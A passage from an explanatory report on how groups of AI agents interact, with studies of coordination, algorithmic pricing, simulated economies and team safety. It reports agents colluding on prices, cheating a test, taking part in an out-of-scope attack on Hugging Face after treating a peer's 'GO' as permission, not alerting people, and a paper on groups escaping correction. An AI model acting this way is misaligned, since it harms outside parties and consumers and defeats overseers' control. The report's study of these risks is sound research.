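The Rust agent is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which requires 3 − 3p = 2 − p, so p = 1/2. By symmetry, the Rust agent also continues half the time. Both continue, and therefore clash, in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of encounters. Each agent gets 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get if both always stood down.

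A false belief about the other side can remove even this much restraint. An agent that mistakes its rival for a vandal expects the rival to ruin the program if the agent stands down, so it values standing down against a rival that continues at 0 instead of 1. Continuing is then no worse than standing down, whatever the rival does. In this simple model, a fight that was only a risk becomes certain when both agents mistake each other's motives.

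If two identical agents follow the same fixed rule and see the same situation, both will continue or both will stand down. To reach either of the two stable outcomes, in which one continues and the other gives way, they need some difference between them or some element of chance. With chance alone, if each agent independently continues with probability p, exactly one continues with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half.

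With these payoffs, the average for each copy is 2(1 − p²), which is highest when p is 0. Two agents that knew they would choose alike would therefore do best to stand down. This assumes the copies' choices are linked, whereas the equilibrium calculation takes the other copy's choice as given.

The migration agents differed in one respect, their target language, but a difference breaks a tie only if everyone knows how to use it. If all three agents had followed the rule that the first language in alphabetical order wins, the job would have gone to Go in seconds. An equally simple convention, such as having sellers name the first price, would resolve the bicycle deadlock. Communication helps because it lets agents agree on such a rule, like the tournament, when no custom provides one.

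Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so copies do not behave identically, but they can still behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, copies that shared a job queue all flooded it with requests.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested whether a small artificial difference between agents would help a group complete more jobs. Nine agents running on the same model requested resources, and the group could complete eight jobs if the requests were well spread. Groups running on the model Sol averaged 6.00 jobs with no extra information, 7.25 when each agent got a different number, and 5.12 when all nine got the same number. Gemini groups averaged 5.04, 7.25 and 5.50 under the same three conditions.

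The experimenters used the same 24 numbers in both conditions and changed only which agents got them. The overall share of requests for the most contested option hardly changed, so the gain came from differences within each group. The remedy did not work for Haiku agents, which chose the same option whether or not they had a number.

### People who share something without knowing it

Flatly contradictory orders may be rare, but it is common for several people to want more of something than there is. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when each of them sends an agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings:

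- **A computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers want jobs done overnight, and the shared budget cannot cover them all. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text that language models process) and the budget allows 100 million.
- **A merge queue.** Four programmers each want a fix added to the same software before a release, and there is not enough time to test every fix.
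- **A clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full, so each booking means moving somebody else's routine visit.
- **A group order or booking.** Personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip for 4, 8 or 16 people, one of whom has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

In each setting, the experimenters compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a team of agents, one for each user, that could message each other. They used up to five models. For the computing budget and the merge queue, the score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while finding a new slot for the patient who had to move.

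| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not send messages did worst with the computing budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

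Few of these failures resembled the migration fight. With the computing budget, the most striking failure was passivity. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good total score can hide bad treatment of the person whose job was stopped.

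Much of the trouble with group bookings was timing. The special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent paid before reading it. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%, compared with 69.5% on the same runs), perhaps because they could still read shared notes about the patients.

Different remedies worked in different settings. Adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and told the others what to prioritise improved use of the computing budget at every team size. When this agent was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight even beat the coordinator. For group bookings, letting only a lead agent pay helped no more than rerunning the scenario, but blocking payment until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. In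 the clinic, a set of instructions that included a rule against putting off urgent patients with alternatives raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator. Much of the gap there came from missing guidance rather than an inability to cooperate.

The experimenters designed the scenarios to create competition and wrote them with the help of language models, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how real offices or clinics would fare. Claude models also judged whether agents had obtained consent, without a check against human judgements. The scores for completed work are more reliable, since a program calculated them from the records of each run.

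The coordinator also knew what every user wanted, an advantage that people may not want to give it. That is harmless when friends order dinner, but in a negotiation it would mean telling one agent both the lowest price Ana would accept and the highest Ben would pay, and trusting it to favour neither. The scores mostly measure how well the group did, so they leave out whatever a user gains from having an agent that works only for them.

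Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces that arise on their own may have no lead agent and no added guidance. The three migration users could hardly have appointed a lead, because they did not know about one another.

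## Automated systems that react to one another

The migration agents clashed because their instructions conflicted. Even when instructions are compatible, programs can produce a result nobody wants because each one reacts to what the others just did. Their reactions can escalate in a loop, many copies of a program can make the same choice at once, or prices can settle above the competitive level without any agreement among sellers.

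### Runaway loops

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on how flies develop. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he kept reloading the page until he worked out what the sellers' pricing programs were doing.

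Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, a rise of nearly 27% a day. A book that started at $100 would cost 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after n rounds:

| Rounds | Price |
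|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | about $1,080 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 51 | about $18.5 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

The price passes $20 million in the 52nd round, less than eight weeks after the start. The formula also fits the prices Eisen saw. Bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57 one evening, and eight more rounds would bring it to about $23.7 million. The listing peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Bordeebook's price followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's, so its program was still using the same rule.

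Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath apparently wanted to have the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its excellent customer ratings to attract a buyer, so its price had to cover buying a copy elsewhere. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have fallen by about a third of a percent per round. It rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, which neither seller could have worked out from its own settings. The video platform's predictions grew without limit for the same reason when e was 1.2. A price cap in either seller's program would have stopped the rise in the book's price.

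A more damaging loop formed in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American share indices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American financial markets.

News of the European debt crisis had unsettled traders all day. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale,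 the same group had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and avoid building up large holdings, probably bought the first batch. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. The fund's program set its selling pace by trading volume, so this burst made it sell faster, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to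 recover.

A simplified calculation shows why the 9% rule was risky. Suppose each contract the program sold led to k contracts of trading in the next minute, including the sale itself. Each contract traded in one minute would then lead to 0.09k contracts in the next through the program. If k were above 1/0.09, or about 11, the program could keep selling faster in response to volume it had caused. Even with k = 5, total volume would eventually reach 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times what other trading produced.

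The high-frequency traders seem to have followed their usual routine. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of every account that traded the contract and found that these traders' holdings moved with prices during the crash as they had on the three days before. These traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Analysts still disagree about the fund's part in the crash. The data firm Nanex argues that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately, while two other researchers found that about half of its orders were of that kind. Chilton (2010), then a member of the futures commission, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

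A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. This is sensible for one firm, but many programs paused at about the same time, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. The exchange's pause had helped because it stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some shares were left with almost no buyers. Orders met placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

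### When every copy makes the same choice

Those trading programs stopped together even though they belonged to different firms. Copies of one AI model may behave even more alike. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards.

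A duplicate name is a small nuisance, but the same habit can disable a shared system, as the job queue experiment shows. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Retrying when a service is busy is normal practice for a single program, but when every copy retried at this rate, the requests flooded the system. An agent that held back would probably just have left more room for the others.

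When AI agents are too similar, they can all make the same error at once, even if each agent is as reliable as before. Suppose 100 companies each use an AI agent to pay invoices, and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading a new invoice format. On average, one company's agent will misread it. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more agents misread it is less than one in ten million. If the agents are identical and always read the format the same way, there is a 1% chance that all 100 misread it.

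Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. If n agents each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance of the number that fail is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

In the invoice example, the standard deviation, or typical spread around the average, is about 1 company when ρ is 0, 3.3 when ρ is 0.1, and almost 10 when ρ is 1. Testing one agent can reveal p but not ρ.

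Many human arrangements depend on people being different. A bank can lend out most of its deposits because its customers rarely all want their money on the same day. Having a colleague check a payment works better if the colleague makes different mistakes, but a second copy of the same agent may make the same ones. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, partly because they will have different backgrounds. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

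### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers' programs can also react to one another and settle at prices that are better for the sellers and higher for their customers. Some of the best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Trade publications suggest that AI pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

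The public data do not show which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article of the same title. The team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

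Stations that buy new software may differ from other stations in other ways, such as having a better manager, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that the brand's headquarters was encouraging it. Headquarters' policy affects whether a station adopts but should not depend on who manages that station. Using this method, the team estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

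Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The 2021 version of Assad and colleagues' study also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted, which is consistent with programs slowly learning that undercutting is unprofitable. Where both had adopted, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

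Fast price matching removes the reward for cutting prices. For example, if two fuel stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, each earns €500 a day. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it earns 10,000 × €0.09 = €900 a day until the other matches the cut. After that, both earn €450 a day. If the rival takes a day to react, the first station gains €400 and then loses €50 a day, so it stays ahead for eight days after the match. If the rival reacts in five minutes, the first station gains about €1.40 and loses it over the next 40 minutes.

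The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. The 2021 version used three signs of adoption instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and found that margins rose by 9% on average. But it also found no increase for stations without competitors, and a rise of about 38% when both stations in a two-station market adopted. Neither version could establish whether neighbouring stations used the same software, which matters because a shared program could coordinate its customers' prices directly.

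Experiments can show what happens when sellers have no shared program. In Krueger and colleagues' test, Q-learning led an agent to cooperate with its own past self. *Institutional AI* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that the same method can also lead independent sellers to high prices without explicit communication. Anthropic placed three to eight language-model agents in a Bertrand game, in which rival sellers of the same product each choose a price. In the simplest version, all buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down to cost. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit.

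When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but does not report how far the prices were above cost. Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because identical sellers in full competition would also charge the same price.

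Other experiments support Anthropic's reading. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites earlier work in which firms run by GPT-4 drifted above the competitive price without communicating, and came close to cartel prices once they could communicate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also saw seller agents drift into high prices without a communication channel, and found that warnings alone often failed to prevent collusion. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient agent has more reason to undercut for a quick gain.

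### Competition law without an agreement

Competition authorities usually look for evidence that rivals communicated. Clark and Ershov explain that it is hard to prove that high prices come from collusion, and that investigators cannot read the pricing rules in human managers' heads. Evidence of communication is more practical to pursue, but it is a poor test for programs that can keep prices high just by watching one another. According to Clark and Ershov, in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no current competition law. Banning software from responding to rivals' prices would be awkward, because buyers hope competing sellers will match each other's price cuts.

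American officials reply that existing law already covers much of this conduct. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports the Justice Department's view that the established principles of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, apply fully to new technology. The department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents.

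*AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court reasoned similarly on July 29, 2026. Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City had sued several hotels and the supplier of Rainmaker, a program that combined the hotels' private data on prices and occupancy and recommended room rates. The hotels could set their own prices but allegedly followed the program about 90% of the time, and rates rose even as occupancy fell. The court said that using an algorithm does not in itself harm competition, but that software can help competitors coordinate without talking directly. It held that the guests had plausibly alleged a conspiracy, but did not decide whether there was one.

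The ruling resolves part of the problem. The hotels' managers chose to give confidential data to a program that their competitors also used, so a court can ask what they agreed to. Two petrol stations whose separate programs read public prices have no such arrangement, and the ruling does not clearly apply to them. Anthropic's agents with the private channel are an intermediate case. Their messages about minimum prices are the sort of evidence a cartel investigator looks for, but in a real market the companies might know nothing about the deal. Someone would have to decide whether an agent can make an unlawful agreement for a principal who never authorised one.

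Some economists suggest that authorities examine pricing rules instead of looking for communication, because a program's rules, unlike a manager's, are in its code. This would suit simple programs like the two booksellers', but a language model's pricing strategy is not written down anywhere for an inspector to read. Clark and Ershov also mention testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. That could work for language models too, if the simulated rivals resemble the real ones. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of a problem grew, firms caught in prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it.

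### A simulated town where wages barely moved

Markets can also go wrong because agents react too little. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 language-model agents and 762 registered businesses. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those who owned businesses could change prices and wages. The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists (one every two hours) and many (six an hour).

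| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue rose because more businesses made sales and each of them sold more. Hardly any owners raised their prices or offered higher pay to attract staff, though one would expect some busy owners in a human town to do so. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. The agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions.

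Agents also kept most of the money given to them directly. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had 96.7% of it nearly two weeks later. Human households typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall. Saving a gift is prudent for one agent, but a government that hands out money to revive trade needs people to spend it.

The simulation is weak evidence about any real economy. The researchers acknowledge that prices were sticky partly by design, and that they did not test whether reminding owners they could raise wages would have been enough to change the result. Replacing the main model, from the Qwen family, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they measured and lowered median wealth by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though only six matched pairs of runs tested this. If one model made most of the decisions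 in a real market, its tendencies could matter more than those of any single owner.

Some of the agents' behaviour resembled that of the job queue. The platform limited how many conversations an agent could have at once, and about 97% of the main model's invitations to talk failed, mostly because of this limit. The agents received a plain error message thousands of times but kept sending invitations at much the same rate.

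The results also depended on how long the researchers watched the agents. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.964. The correlation fell to 0.832 in four 12-week runs and to 0.752 in a single 26-week run. Anyone who stopped after two weeks would have thought the distribution of wealth was nearly fixed.

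## Agents that form groups nobody planned

The petrol stations' programs and the Lakeside agents affected one another because people had put them in the same market. Agents can also find one another even when their developers try to keep them apart. In July 2026, roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had intended to work alone took part in a joint attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

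OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They work at METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

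### A request for help

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards removed. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code, the flag. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's designers think that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. The agents rarely gave up. While looking for a way around their tasks, a few noticed that they shared an internal software store with other agents and could leave messages there.

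On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But a public paper they had read about the test led them to believe that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the scoring worked. In fact, OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had got its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, which made it hard for any of them to tell the others that they were wrong about the scoring.

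On July 11, one agent showed the others a way into Hugging Face's systems. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. Many recognised that this was not part of their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another stopped because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company's systems. When a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated the message as authorisation and resumed. The third agent was not a principal and had no more right to approve an attack than the hesitant agent did.

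Some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. None alerted a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so. One of these thought of reporting some exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task.

Agents had already begun leaving one another notes during training in May, a habit that OpenAI traces to training some agents to work together. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. New agents set up another board within days.

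### How much the group mattered

It is hard to tell how much the group changed its members. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of those that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat. Anderson suggests they may have been easier to influence because the group's conduct helped justify what they were already doing. The 90% figure therefore describes an unusual set of agents, and nobody has rerun the test without a board to see how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

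The agents' stated reasons don't settle it either. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 21 as wanting to help peers, with many agents having several motives. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models whose agents had taken part, and the investigators say they could not rule out that it misled them. They have stronger evidence about what the group could do. Agents passed on discoveries before their runs ended, and some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, so the agents using the board together learned things that no single agent could have.

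OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, did not run on these tests. Anderson writes that the company had intentionally disabled monitoring, while OpenAI says only that it had not extended the monitors to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors. It also found that models can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so the incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary deployed agents would behave this way.

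Anderson also reports a case outside OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public websites. He considers this case less serious than OpenAI's. Both happened during cybersecurity tests, where agents have the skills to get around barriers and a reason to look for ways around them.

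### Why correctable agents can form an uncorrectable group

Many of OpenAI's agents were misbehaving before they met. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group can also escape correction when each member would accept it on its own. In the paper, an agent is corrigible, or correctable, if it would rather wait for a person's approval than act at once or shut itself off.

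The starting point is a simple argument for why an agent might want to wait. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is and allows the action only when it would help, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

People make mistakes, which lowers the value of waiting. Let μ be the agent's average estimate of what the action is worth, σ its uncertainty (the standard deviation of a bell-shaped range of estimates), and β how error-prone it thinks the person is. The agent waits if:

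|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

So an agent stops deferring when it is confident enough about the action and doubtful enough about the person.

Other agents can upset this balance. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, two rival nations each have an AI system that can respond to a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each pair is the payoff to A's system:

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
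| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is correctable on its own. If B is on and waits, A gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. If B acts, A gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting. Both waiting and both acting are therefore stable outcomes. If the probability that A assigns to B acting is q, A can expect 4 − q from acting and 6 − 4q from waiting, so it should act when q is above two-thirds. Each system might then act mainly because it expects the other to.

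The agents need not be rivals. In Agrawal and colleagues' main model, everyone receives the same payoff and the agents differ only in what they believe. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, a group of individually correctable agents is also correctable, whatever its size, because one agent's action adds the same amount to each of another agent's options and so cannot change which option is best.

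The guarantee can fail if the actions affect each other's value. Suppose one agent proposes to cut a shop's prices and another proposes to advertise the shop, and each estimates that its action is worth 0.4 on average. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so each would wait for approval. But advertising works better when prices are low, so doing both brings a bonus of 0.15. If the pricing agent goes ahead, the advertising agent's action is worth 0.55, which is above the limit, so it also goes ahead without approval. The same is true in reverse, so both acting without approval is a stable outcome.

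The result shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The agents in the model choose once, at the same time and without talking, and each knows what the other believes. Agrawal and colleagues also count a group as uncorrectable if any stable outcome has an agent that prefers not to wait, even though all the agents may wait in another stable outcome. In the main model, the failure also depends on human error, because waiting would never be the worse choice if the person always decided correctly. But even a small bonus can break the guarantee.

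### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Experimental evidence suggests that agents can become less safe in a group even when they all cooperate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. The study used five Claude models, and every member of a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents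 had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

The sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview than for the single agent, so the teams missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model that does badly in a team on one task may do well on another. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

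Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers who had each written one part often didn't run the finished program on real data. When someone noticed that it was missing sick patients, teams were less likely to fix it. The agent at OpenAI that decided reporting was not its task reasoned similarly.

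To test this explanation, they estimated how much better each arrangement did than an ordinary team, and then how much of the advantage remained after allowing for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, finding and fixing |
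|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The document was a statement of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It did not make teams test more, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious. Combining the safety lead and the document worked most reliably in both tasks. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close it either, perhaps because each of the eight agents could still assume that another would check.

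The link to diffusion of responsibility was much weaker in the news task, where it consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The labels for the agents' behaviour also came from an AI model. The evidence for the safety lead is stronger because the experimenters assigned the role and compared the results. But the experiments tested only Claude models, and both tasks forced a trade-off that many real projects do not.

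Leadership alone does not solve the problem. The OpenAI message board also had coordinators, and the most active one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was running. It organised hundreds of agents very capably, but mostly to find ways of cheating the test.

### Spotting a liar and hearing a lone witness

Members of a group also have to decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this in two ways. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, relying on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

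The second test gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual members also held facts that should have changed the group's choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups running on other models did so in only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The other groups did worse than chance because discussion kept returning to what everyone already knew. Some members either never mentioned their private facts or mentioned them without pressing the point.

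More suspicion would help in the first test but do harm in the second. Suppose the shared evidence favours one option by 2 points, and a single source reports a fact worth 3 points in favour of a second option. An agent that multiplies such reports by a trust level t will switch to the second option if 3t is greater than 2, which means t is above two-thirds. No single value of t works in both tests, because the agent should switch if the source is the only one who knows the truth but not if the source is lying.

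An agent can judge a lone report better by considering why no other member supports it. The lying scout contradicted others about things they could also see, whereas a fact that only one member knows may contradict nobody. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so one model can have both skills. Anthropic points out that human institutions make similar distinctions. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents that meet for the first time usually have no court to turn to and no reputations at risk if they lie.

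The "GO" message raises a different problem because it was an order, not a report. An agent can believe what a peer tells it about the world without accepting that peer's permission to act. The agents on the board partly recognised the danger of false messages. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 adopted digital signatures. But a signature shows only who sent a message, not whether the sender has the right to approve an attack.

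### Conventions without instruction

The agents signed their messages and set up personal mailboxes, though nobody had told them to do either. At least two agents seem to have invented mailboxes independently. The first mailbox stayed empty. About five hours later, another agent set one up because the main list of messages had grown too long, and others eventually copied it. The agents also used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. One agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to an absent teammate. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected, and the teammate later thanked it.

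Unlike those agents, the agents in a study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, had no practical reason to coordinate. Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026) describes how the researchers gave each agent one of two meaningless options, then repeatedly showed one agent the choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most of the ten models still tended to pick the more popular option, and whole groups could settle on one choice.

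De Marzo and colleagues found that all the models followed the same mathematical pattern and differed only in one number, the "majority force", which measures how strongly the popular choice attracts an agent. The pattern also appears in a physical model of magnets, in which many atoms line up in the same direction. In the textbook version of that model, if the popular option leads by a share m of the group and the force is b, the next agent picks it with probability:

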